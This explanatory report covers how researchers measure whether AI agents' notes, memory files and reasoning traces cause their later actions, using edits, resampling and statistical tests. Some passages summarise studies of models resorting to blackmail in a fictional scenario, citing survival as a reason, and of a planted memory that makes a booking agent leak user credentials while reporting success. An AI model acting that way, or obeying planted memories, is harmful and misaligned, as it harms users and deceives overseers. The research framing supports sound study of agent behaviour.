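# Do AI agents use the notes and memory they write? How it is measured and what has been found

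## What agents write down and how a note can reach a later action

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or querying a website, sees the result, and chooses again. It also writes a good deal for its own later use, including reasoning, plans, lessons, and sometimes whole folders of notes. In this report, a record is any such text that could inform a later action. A record may cause the agent's next action or only accompany it, and the two cases look much alike from the outside.

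Developers make agents write notes because a language model keeps information from one job to the next only if software saves it and shows it to the model again.

### The agent loop

*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that plans a trip to Beijing for a woman called Alice. The agent orders plane tickets and gets the flight times from the ticket office. It then picks two sights, the Summer Palace and the Forbidden City, and Alice approves. It schedules the Summer Palace first because she can spend the afternoon of her arrival there and stay for the sunset. That choice depends on the flight times from two steps earlier, which the model can use only because they are still in its context, the text it can see when it chooses its next action.

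The user's request is only a small part of that text, according to Anthropic's guide *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The text can also include standing instructions, tool descriptions, file contents and the results of earlier actions. When a long job exceeds the space available, the software removes older text or replaces it with a summary. This is a context reset, and only what the agent or its software saved carries over. Every new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has the same effect because it starts with a fresh context. When developers use Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which gives a model a folder of files to keep, their prompts automatically include a warning to the model: "Your context window might be reset at any moment".

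Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the whole arrangement into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The first equation gives the action. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or a tool's output. The function $\mathcal{R}$ uses that input to search the memory $M_t$ and returns part of it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, where $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers learned in training. It takes the input, the returned memory and the current goals $g_t$, and produces the action $a_t$. The second equation gives the next state of the memory. The update function $\mathcal{U}$ takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$, such as a passed test, and produces $M_{t+1}$. Du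 writes that in a well-designed system, $\mathcal{U}$ not only adds entries but also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes.

In the first equation, memory appears only inside $\mathcal{R}$, so a record that $\mathcal{R}$ does not return cannot influence the action, however good it is. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula, saying that memory works through retrieval and does not change the model's weights. Even a record that is returned may have no effect, because a function can ignore one of its arguments. The equation also holds for a model that would have chosen the same action if $\mathcal{R}$ had returned nothing.

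The two equations depend on each other, since actions determine what goes into memory and memory can shape later actions. Du warns that one bad entry can therefore contaminate the memory for many steps.

### Four kinds of record

The shortest-lived record is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before an action (also called a scratchpad or chain of thought). It may not outlast the turn. When a model hosts a game of Hangman, it picks a secret word in its reasoning, but the chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn, so the model no longer has the word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) documents this failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5.

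They also proved that no model in this position can play properly. Suppose the board shows a four-letter word with "a" second and "e" last, so that "game" and "lake" both fit, and the player guesses "k". The right answer depends on which word the model chose, but the model can see only the conversation, which is identical in both cases. It is therefore equally likely to answer yes whichever word it chose, and randomness does not help. A private notepad outside the conversation did help. It had sections for goals and plans, facts, and current inferences, and the software put it back into the prompt on every turn.

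A plan or to-do list usually lasts longer than a reasoning trace, until the task ends or the context is reset. An agent can keep the plan longer by saving it to a file. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends that an agent use the first session to create a progress log and a checklist of features before the main work begins. In each later session, the agent reads both at the start and updates the log at the end.

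Records in a memory store last even longer, because they are kept in files or a database that outlasts the context. A record can be a full history, which logs the observations and actions of an earlier attempt, or a distilled lesson, which is a short rule or summary that the agent draws from such attempts. Du gives the example of a user who corrected the format of a date on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The three corrections are history, and the lesson is "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Most systems need an explicit prompt or a hand-made rule to turn histories into lessons.

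The last kind is files and skills that an agent keeps across sessions and uses as its own tools. A skill can be a program. For example, after Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, verified a routine, it saved the routine as runnable JavaScript with a description in plain English, and it later combined saved routines for new tasks. These kinds overlap, and the same fact can pass from a reasoning trace into a plan, then a log, then a rule in a file.

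### What a memory folder looks like

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, published the templates and many entries from real agents' notes. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a small simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and set it no task. Thirteen copies each ran for thirty hours. Every hour, the software reset the agent's session and the island and kept only the agent's folder. The researchers used the hourly reset because, with Claude Code's own summarising alone, the agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

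The folder held two main memory files. The episodic file recorded what happened, one entry per line, each with a time, a one-sentence summary and a short paragraph of detail. The agent could add entries but was told never to rewrite or delete them. The semantic file recorded what the agent knew and could do, sorted by topic, and its template suggested tagging each entry as verified, fact, mistake or hypothesis. The agent was told to rewrite a belief in this file as soon as something disproved it, and to leave out dates and anything temporary. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message telling it to update its files.

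The entries are practical. Agent 9 recorded a ten-step route to the island's highest point, with coordinates, as well as the peak heights of throws at different speeds and the fact that walking into a block does not push it. It also listed small programs it had written, with advice on when to run them. Agent 12 wrote a script that laid out the blocks as a Christmas tree. The files grew steadily, and agents seldom deleted anything.

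At the start of each session, the software loaded the whole semantic file but only the times and one-line summaries from the episodic file. The agent had to open the episodic file to read the paragraphs of detail.

In an entry tagged "verified", agent 12 wrote that jumping barely lifts the body and is "useless for climbing real obstacles", and advised against trying. The entry was false. Other agents climbed the island's platforms by jumping repeatedly, but agent 12 never got onto one.

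### Following one note

Suppose a coding agent tries on Tuesday to change a table in a company's staging database, the copy developers use to test changes before making them in the real one. The attempt fails, and an engineer explains that the staging database is read-only until Friday. On Wednesday, in a new session, someone asks the agent to test another change. For the engineer's explanation to affect what the agent does on Wednesday, the agent has to write it down, the memory store has to keep it, the agent or its software has to retrieve it, the text has to enter the model's context, and the model has to act on it.

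The agent may not write the fact down. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for Claude Code's memory, the model decides what would be useful in a future conversation, and some sessions save nothing. The agent may also write a poor note, such as "database locked, try later", with no name or date. Even "until Friday" is ambiguous a week later, though Claude Code stamps many of its memory files with the time of the last change. Under the island's template, the fact would go in the episodic log rather than the semantic file because it is temporary, and the detail in that log does not reload.

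The note must then survive each time the agent summarises its history. Du describes an agent that handles fifty interactions a day and repeatedly condenses its own history. An instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but tends to vanish by the third, because each pass drops whatever comes up rarely. The staging note could be lost the same way, since it is a single remark that matters once. In Claude Code, an instruction that a user gave only in conversation can also disappear when the software summarises the session, whereas the project's main instruction file is reloaded from disk.

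Even if the note "staging is read-only until Friday" is saved, a search for similar text may well miss it on Wednesday, because the request "test the new migration" shares no words with it. Du gives the example of "Why did that crash?", which is a bad query for finding a crash log from two sessions back. Claude Code instead uses an index with one line per memory, and the agent opens the longer files when it judges that it needs them. If the index line reads "database notes", the agent may not open the file.

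An agent can find the right file and still not have the relevant sentence in its context. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. If the agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper normally starts without the main agent's notes. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for the memory tool, an agent that has to answer a customer lists its folder and sees a file of service guidelines and a file of refund policies. It opens only the guidelines before starting work, so its context includes the name of the refund file but none of its contents.

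A model may read a note telling it not to write to the staging database and do so anyway. Anthropic says that Claude treats loaded notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. A developer who needs a guarantee has to install a hook, a script that runs regardless of what the model decides. Models also recall notes in the middle of a long context less reliably than notes at either end. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, following the note and avoiding the database after the note is out of date.

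### Write-only memory

Memory is write-only when its records never affect what the agent does. Either no later session reads the record, or the record returns to the context and the agent acts exactly as it would have without it. "Write-only" is a slightly loose name for the second case, since the record was read, but the result for the agent's behaviour is the same. In Du's notation, either $\mathcal{R}$ never returns the record, or $\mathcal{R}$ returns it and $\pi_\theta$ assigns the same probabilities to the possible actions as it would have without it.

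The second form occurs in practice. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined 8,000 attempts by agents with memory systems to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Most of the memory entries it assessed were irrelevant to the bug the agent was trying to fix, and agents did not use most of the relevant ones.

A log of file reads shows whether an agent opened a note, but not whether the note affected what the agent did next. The text of a note also usually stays in the context of the agent that wrote it until the next reset, so writing the note may help that agent before then, even if no later session opens the file.

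Whether an agent completes its task is a poor guide to whether a note caused its later action. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent tests the change on a local copy and everything works. The note may have led it to do that. But a settings file already in the context may have marked staging as locked, or the agent may have tried staging, met an error and switched. Or the model may have learned in training that a local copy is a sensible place to test, and would have used one without the note. Failure is no more informative, since an agent can follow a good note and then fail for an unrelated reason. Behind similar success rates, *Delivered, Not Used* found useful guidance in tasks that failed and harmful detours in tasks that succeeded. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) makes a related criticism of benchmarks that report only final accuracy, since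 a wrong answer may come from what the system stored, how it searched, or what the model did with the text.

Agent 12 is a harder case because its note matches its behaviour. It wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never climbed. The note may have kept it on the ground each time the file reloaded. But an agent that had failed to work out how to climb would also have written such a note and stayed on the ground, with or without the file. Reading the file more closely can't separate these explanations. A researcher would have to change the entry and run the agent again, which Cloos and colleagues did with three of their agents, but not with agent 12.

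## How to test whether a note changed what the agent did

An intervention deliberately changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. To test whether the entry about jumping kept agent 12 on the ground, a researcher could restart the agent on the same island with the same files, but edit the entry to recommend jumping repeatedly. If agents with the edited entry climb more often than agents with the original one, the entry affects what they do.

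### Presence, content and direction

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently on two tries. The researcher therefore has to compare probabilities. Let $\pi(a \mid s, m)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ next when the record is $m$ and everything else is $s$, which covers the task, the rest of the context, and the state of the files and websites the agent works with. The record has a causal effect in this situation if replacing $m$ with some other text $m'$ changes these probabilities. One measure of the change is

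$$D(m, m') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s, m) - \pi(a \mid s, m')\big|$$

$D$ is 0 if each action has the same probability with both texts, and 1 if the agent never takes any of the same actions with the two texts.

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, writes the replacement as $\mathrm{do}(\mathcal{C}=\mathcal{S})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the memory the model sees and $\mathcal{S}$ is what the researcher puts there. This notation, from causal statistics, distinguishes forcing a memory into the context from observing that it was there. The distinction matters because agents that open a note about databases may be the ones with hard database tasks, so comparing them with agents that never opened it would mix the effect of the note with the difficulty of the task.

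The result also depends on which text replaces the note. Pick one action of interest and let $P(m)$ be its probability with record $m$. Then

$$\text{presence effect} = P(\text{filler}) - P(\text{no slot})$$

$$\text{content effect} = P(\text{note}) - P(\text{filler})$$

Here the slot is the place in the context where the record normally appears, and filler is meaningless text put there. The two effects add up to $P(\text{note}) - P(\text{no slot})$. A deletion test can measure only this sum. Irrelevant but fluent text can replace the filler in both formulas.

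A content effect still leaves open whether the agent did what the note recommends. A note about a locked database might make an agent more cautious in general, whichever database it names. To test for direction, the researcher writes two versions of the note, $m_A$ recommending action $A$ and $m_B$ recommending action $B$, and computes

$$\text{directed effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(A \mid s, m_A) - \pi(A \mid s, m_B) + \pi(B \mid s, m_B) - \pi(B \mid s, m_A)\big]$$

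The score is 1 if the agent always follows the note, 0 if editing the note does not, on balance, move the agent towards either recommendation, and negative if the agent tends to do the opposite of what the note recommends.

In this hypothetical example, an agent gets 100 tasks that each involve testing a database change, and the researcher records where the agent runs its first command in each task.

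| What the slot holds | Staging | Local copy | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slot at all | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Filler | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| "Staging is read-only until Friday, use the local copy" | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| "The local copy is broken until Friday, use staging" | 78% | 12% | 10% |

For the action "use staging", the presence effect is 52 − 60 = −8 points and the content effect of the original note is 20 − 52 = −32 points. Deleting the note and its slot would have shown only the combined effect of 40 points. The directed effect is half the sum of (70 − 12) and (78 − 20), or 58 points. $D$ between the two notes is also 58 points, so all of the change in behaviour was in the direction of the notes.

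In real systems, a memory can change an agent's actions without guiding it to the right one. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tested robot control programs rather than language-model agents, but the measurement problem is the same. In one task, a robot has to return a block to the tray it came from. By then both trays are empty and the camera image is identical whichever tray was the origin, so only the robot's memory can identify the correct tray. The researchers gave the robot each of the two possible memories in turn. Its movements changed in all 64 pairs, but it chose the correct tray with both memories and on every repeat in only 20. At a later decision in a task about swapping blocks, the movements again changed in every pair, but the robot made the same choice with either memory.

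### The first experiments, on reasoning

Researchers first used this kind of test on reasoning traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer or only justified an answer it had already reached. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question, most three to six sentences long.

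They then changed the traces in four ways. They cut a trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. They had another model insert a mistake and let the original model continue from there. They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. They also had a model reword the trace without seeing the question, in case the original wording carried information that human readers would miss.

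In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the percentages and got 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model evidently used the altered sentence, because it calculated 6%. That was not among the choices, and the model picked 4.67%.

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and on two sets accuracy fell slightly. Rewording it made little difference. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could often answer confidently without reasoning.

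Those results come from a 2023 model answering exam questions, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to today's agents. The method remains more useful than the percentages, but it has limits. The paper acknowledges that each test could rule out one explanation but could not establish that the stated reasoning was a true account, because there was no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

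### Eight ways to change a record

The simplest intervention is to delete the note and its heading. This measures the combined effect of having any text in that slot and of what the note says. If the agent acts as before, it may have ignored the note, but it may also have had the same fact from somewhere else or have been about to take that action anyway. The two effects can also cancel out, if having any text in the slot pushes the agent toward an action and the note's content pushes it away.

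A researcher can instead empty the slot, deleting the text but leaving the heading. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a study of four memory frameworks, leaving the line "Here are some examples:" with nothing under it. Comparing the empty slot with full deletion isolates the effect of the heading, which might by itself prompt a model to imitate past successes. If the agent acts the same with the empty slot as with the full note, the text under the heading probably had no effect, with the same exceptions as for deletion.

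Another test replaces the note with meaningless filler, so that there is still text where the note was. A model performs some computation for every token (word fragment) it reads or writes, so a long note gives it extra computation before it acts, regardless of content. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, controlled for this by using as many dots as the original reasoning had tokens. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaced a whole reasoning trace with a single "...", citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. However, a single ellipsis doesn't match the length of a page of reasoning, and a page of dots is unlike the text a model normally reads. If an agent acts the same with filler as with the real note, the test has found no effect from the note's content, though the presence of a note may still have an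 effect.

Shuffling puts the steps of a stored history in random order to test whether the agent uses their sequence. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, it may have needed only the facts, or the shuffling may not have disrupted the order enough. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, the steps keep their labels ("Action 1", "Action 3"), so a capable model could put them back in order.

Irrelevant text is fluent and correctly formatted but about something else. For example, the agent might read "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" instead of advice on searching Wikipedia. Unlike filler, irrelevant text controls for fluency. But if the replacement is a full history from another task, it still shows the format of a good answer, and an agent that needed only the format will do just as well with it. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the agent may have lost useful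 advice or followed useless advice. Running filler as well helps tell the two apart.

Corruption means damaging the record itself, either by inserting mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues did, or by overwriting some of the words. The example in Zhao and colleagues' study replaces scattered words with markers reading CORRUPTED and a number. Most of the advice is still readable, including the instruction to look up the exact name when search results conflict. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, it may be ignoring the note, or it may be understanding the advice from the words that remain. With inserted mistakes, the model may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

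In a counterfactual edit, the researcher changes one fact in the note to an equally plausible alternative, such as "staging" to "the local copy". This is the edit to use for measuring whether the agent's behavior shifts in the direction of the new fact. If the behavior doesn't change, the agent may not be using the fact, or the rest of the note may still imply the original. Mouseli and Moayedi found that editing only the statements about which file was locked changed one decision, while replacing the entire reasoning trace redirected many.

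A swap between runs replaces the whole record with one from another run of the same agent. The replacement is natural text in the agent's own style, and all its sentences support the same conclusion. The researcher needs to check that the two runs called for different actions, because if both notes lead to the same action, the swap won't change the behaviour of even an agent that follows its notes exactly.

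### Resampling instead of editing

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in cutting a reasoning trace short and demanding an answer. If the decisive step always comes near the end, every answer forced before it will be poor, and the early sentences that led the model towards that step will look useless.

Their alternative is to let the model finish. For a sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence $T_i$ and went on to a final answer. Often $T_i$ was just $S_i$ in other words, so they kept only the cases in which the two differed in meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. The importance of the sentence is then

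$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer after resampling. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

On 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, forcing the model to answer made the calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step. Many of the calculations had followed almost automatically from the plan.

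A resampled sentence can return later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed the idea again each time it reappeared, and called the number of removals needed its resilience. They applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone over an affair. Sentences about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after roughly one to four removals. Their complete absence hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail, though an overseer would naturally read them as the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

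One way to test a saved note is to go back to the point before the agent wrote it, let the agent write a different one, and compare what it does after each. This takes more computation than editing the file, but it produces only notes that the agent might have written.

### When the same fact is somewhere else

Deleting a note tests whether the agent needed that copy of the information. If a note and a settings file both mark the staging database as locked, the agent may still avoid the database when the researcher deletes only one of them. Either deletion would then suggest that the agent ignores the deleted copy, and the researcher would have to remove both to see that the agent was using the information.

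The second copy may be hard to find because it can be in an earlier tool result, in a file the agent opens later, or in the model's training. Mouseli and Moayedi kept the full history of events in the prompt in every condition of their main tests, and they acknowledge that old reasoning may matter more once the software removes or summarises earlier observations.

The cleanest approach is to reset the context so that only the note still contains the fact. The fact should also be one the model could not have guessed or learned in training, such as an arbitrary port number or a secret word. The Hangman experiments met the first condition, since only the private notepad still held the chosen word. The robot experiment uses a similar design, in which two different histories lead to the same current situation.

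A reset only tests whether the agent can use a note when it has no other source. An agent that passes may still ignore its notes in ordinary work, where the same facts are easier to get from the conversation or the code. To test ordinary work, a researcher should leave those other copies in place and make a counterfactual edit to the note, so that it contradicts them and the agent has to act on one or the other.

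### Two runs of the same agent

Before attributing a difference between two runs to the note, a researcher has to know how much runs differ when the same setup is repeated. This difference, the rerun baseline, is larger than one might expect.

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, software and settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 21.4% of the bugs in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. If the agent had had notes in the best run but not in the worst, an experimenter might have credited the notes with a five-point improvement that was only chance variation.

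Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in results, although it is the usual way to make a model less random. Temperature controls how freely a model samples words, but rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still produced differences. The setting also changed the agent under test, and one model's average fell from 31.4% at its normal temperature to 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends averaging repeated answers instead.

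The baseline matters just as much when the measure is whether an answer changed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a common yes-or-no score, which counts reasoning as faithful if replacing it with filler changes the prediction. When answers are sampled, some change by chance, so a model that doesn't use its reasoning can still score above zero. If 15% of answers change between identical runs and 18% change after an intervention, the intervention accounts for very little of the change.

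*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which studies changes in how models tend to behave, compares two samples from the same unchanged model to confirm that its instrument detects no change. The method it adapts also uses positive controls, which are changes with a known effect that the instrument ought to detect. An experiment on notes could use a note with an instruction that the agent is almost certain to follow as its positive control. If even that note has no measurable effect, a null result for the ordinary notes is little evidence that the agent ignored them.

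### How many tasks it takes

Suppose an agent completes about 60% of its tasks, and a researcher runs 100 tasks with the note and 100 without. Treating the two groups as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.136$$

or about 14 percentage points. An observed difference of zero is therefore compatible with a note that helps by 13 points and with one that does as much harm. If the note really raised success by 10 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Detecting a true 5-point effect four times in five would take around 1,500 tasks in each group. Studies of agent memory are often much smaller. Zhao and colleagues used between 100 and 134 tasks on several of their benchmarks, so a change of a few points in any single comparison there could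 easily be chance, and "no change" could hide an effect that a developer would care about.

In the invented database example, the content effect is −32 points with a margin of error of about 13, so it is clearly real. The presence effect is −8 points with a margin of error of about 14, so it might be zero.

Running both conditions on the same tasks makes better use of them, because some tasks are easy for the agent with or without the note and a paired comparison cancels that out. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

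$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two success rates and the last term is the correlation between the scores, task by task. To take another invented case, let the agent solve 66 of 100 tasks with the note and 60 without it, with nine tasks solved only with the note and three only without. An unpaired analysis gives 6 points with a margin of 13. The paired analysis gives the same 6 points with a margin of 7. That is a large improvement for no extra work, though it still does not quite exclude zero.

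Pairing helps less when the agent's results vary from run to run. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent solved 52.9% of the bugs at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. On many tasks, then, the two runs in a pair would differ by chance alone. Repeating each task and averaging the scores reduces this part of the noise. In one example, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would let researchers detect effects about a quarter as large as they could without averaging. Repeats do not count as new tasks, however. An analysis that treats ten attempts at each of ten bugs as 100 separate bugs will report far too small a margin of error.

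A researcher who wants to claim that a note has no effect needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then shows that the plausible range for the note's effect lies within that limit in either direction. Zhang and colleagues used this test to check that irrelevant differences in a robot's past did not change its choices, and they required the whole 90% interval to fall inside the limits. With two unpaired groups of 100 and success near 60%, a 90% interval extends about 11 percentage points either side of the observed difference, so the experiment could not rule out a 10-point effect even if both groups had the same success rate.

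### Edits that look wrong to the model

An edited note may be so strange that the agent reacts to the strangeness rather than the content. For example, a coding agent that finds its memory file full of symbols might stop to investigate the damage. A researcher who counted any change of action would record this as use of the note.

Inserting text that the model would not have written itself can also hide an effect. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning. They wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in another context. These insertions had small, unstable effects on the final decision. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail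 disappeared. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed about 25% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled ones. The models seem to have ignored many of the inserted sentences or quickly overwritten them. A researcher who tested only handwritten sentences would have concluded that doubts written in the reasoning hardly matter.

Several methods can limit the problem. *LIFT* (2025), a study of training models to reason more faithfully, includes a measure that cuts the reasoning trace short, which avoids adding an unnatural sentence. It records how far the log-probability of the answer falls, which can reveal a loss of confidence before the answer changes. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that lead agents into harmful actions. It uses a language model to rewrite a suspect memory, removing the harmful instruction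 but keeping the harmless facts and structure, and discards any case in which the rewriting fails. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is also a useful control. If a paraphrase changes the agent's behaviour as much as a counterfactual edit does, the edited fact is probably not what changed the behaviour.

Resampling produces only text the agent might have written itself, so it cannot show what the agent would do with a note an attacker planted.

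### Scoring the action

A note can change an agent's actions a lot while barely changing its task success. In the invented database example, the note cut the use of staging from 60% to 20%. Suppose the agent completes 62% of the tasks without the note and 64% with it. The difference is small because an agent that gets an error from staging usually switches to the local copy and finishes anyway.

Lanham and colleagues found the same mismatch in their exam questions. On a set of logic problems, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the model's answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other set except algebra. The robot program succeeded in all 20 of its ordinary trials on the tray task, but it chose the correct tray reliably in only 20 of 64 pairs of decisions. The paired test was deliberately severe, with no clue in the camera image, but the ordinary trials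 did not reveal the weakness at all.

Scoring the next action also reduces random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs often diverge within the first few per cent of their text, and small early differences grow into different strategies. By the end of a long task, the effect of one note is mixed with the effects of everything that happened afterwards.

Pan and colleagues test whether a memory changed what a tool-using agent did by restoring the agent to its exact state before a decision. They continue from there twice, once with the original memories and once with a single memory rewritten. Both runs use the same model, tools and random seed, and they repeat the pair and take a majority vote. They compare the first decision the agent executes, checking whether it chose a different tool, gave the tool different inputs, or changed the order of its steps. Then they let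 both runs finish and score the consequences separately.

In their example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, and another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent reports a successful booking but leaks the user's credentials. Of these two memories, only the routine-looking one prevents the leak when rewritten. Neither the text of the memories nor the reported success would have shown that this memory caused the leak.

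Scoring only the agent's first action can miss a note's effect. An agent that has just read a note about a database may begin by listing files, as it would have done without the note, and reach the relevant decision ten steps later. The researcher has to choose that decision before seeing the results and replay from there. The replays also add up, since testing five memories takes five extra replays at every decision. Pan and colleagues therefore use replays only to train a second model, which estimates the risk of each memory before the agent acts.

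## Reasoning at the moment of action and reasoning kept from earlier steps

A reasoning trace can affect an agent's actions at two points. While writing the trace, the agent works something out, and its next action may depend on the result. If the trace stays in the context, the agent can also reread it several steps later, as it would a note. An experiment that simply turns reasoning off removes both the computation done in writing the trace and the memory that rereading it provides.

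The standard prompt format for Qwen3, a family of open models, lets a model reason on every turn but drops that reasoning from the context before the next turn, much as the chat software in the Hangman experiments did. Mouseli and Moayedi used this feature to measure the effect of reasoning at the moment of action separately from the effect of keeping earlier reasoning.

### A task about locked files

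Their agent manages three log files and report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked. It gives one command per turn for up to eight turns. The opening message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it was, but not whether it is now locked.

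Suppose beta.log starts locked, and the job unlocks it after the second command and locks it again after the sixth. The agent has to combine three messages from different turns to work out that the file is locked again, or spend a turn checking. All the messages stay in the context, and a simple program that replays them tracks every lock correctly, so an agent that moves a locked file has failed to use information it could see.

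The researchers ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are small by current standards, with about eight and nine billion parameters. Each can use the same weights either to reason before giving a command or to give one immediately. The violation rate $V$ is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file, excluding files already in the archive.

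| Before each command | Kept from the agent's earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The two effects are differences between rows:

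$$\Delta_{\text{generate}} = V(\text{no reasoning, commands}) - V(\text{reasoning, commands})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{retain}} = V(\text{reasoning, commands}) - V(\text{reasoning, everything kept})$$

For Qwen3-8B in the ordinary eight-turn episodes, generating reasoning cut violations by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining reasoning from earlier steps cut them by a further 0.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. The researchers concluded with 95% confidence that the retention effect was at most 7.6% of the generation effect. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating reasoning cut violations by 10.4 points and retaining it cut them by a further 1.4. But the retention effect could be as much as 44% of the generation effect, so the evidence that retention matters little is much weaker for this model.

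The agents that reasoned committed fewer violations even though they did more of the task. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 files per episode and completed the whole task in 76% of episodes, compared with 0.82 files and 44% without it. Reasoning also lowered the violation rate in every size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Losing track of the flips explains few of the failures by agents without reasoning. In 106 of the 112 cases where Qwen3-8B moved a locked log file without reasoning, the latest explicit message about that file had given its state as locked, and no flip had occurred since. These agents also checked locks more often than the reasoning agents did. They had the correct information and still gave the wrong command, which suggests that reasoning helped the other agents apply the rule as well as keep track of the locks.

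Qwen3.5-9B completed the task in 65% of episodes when its old reasoning stayed in the context and 53% when it did not, a benefit that violation rates don't measure. Qwen3-8B showed no such gain. Much of Qwen3.5-9B's gain seems to come from locking report.txt more often before finishing, but the researchers did not examine what the kept reasoning contained about that step.

### When old reasoning does help

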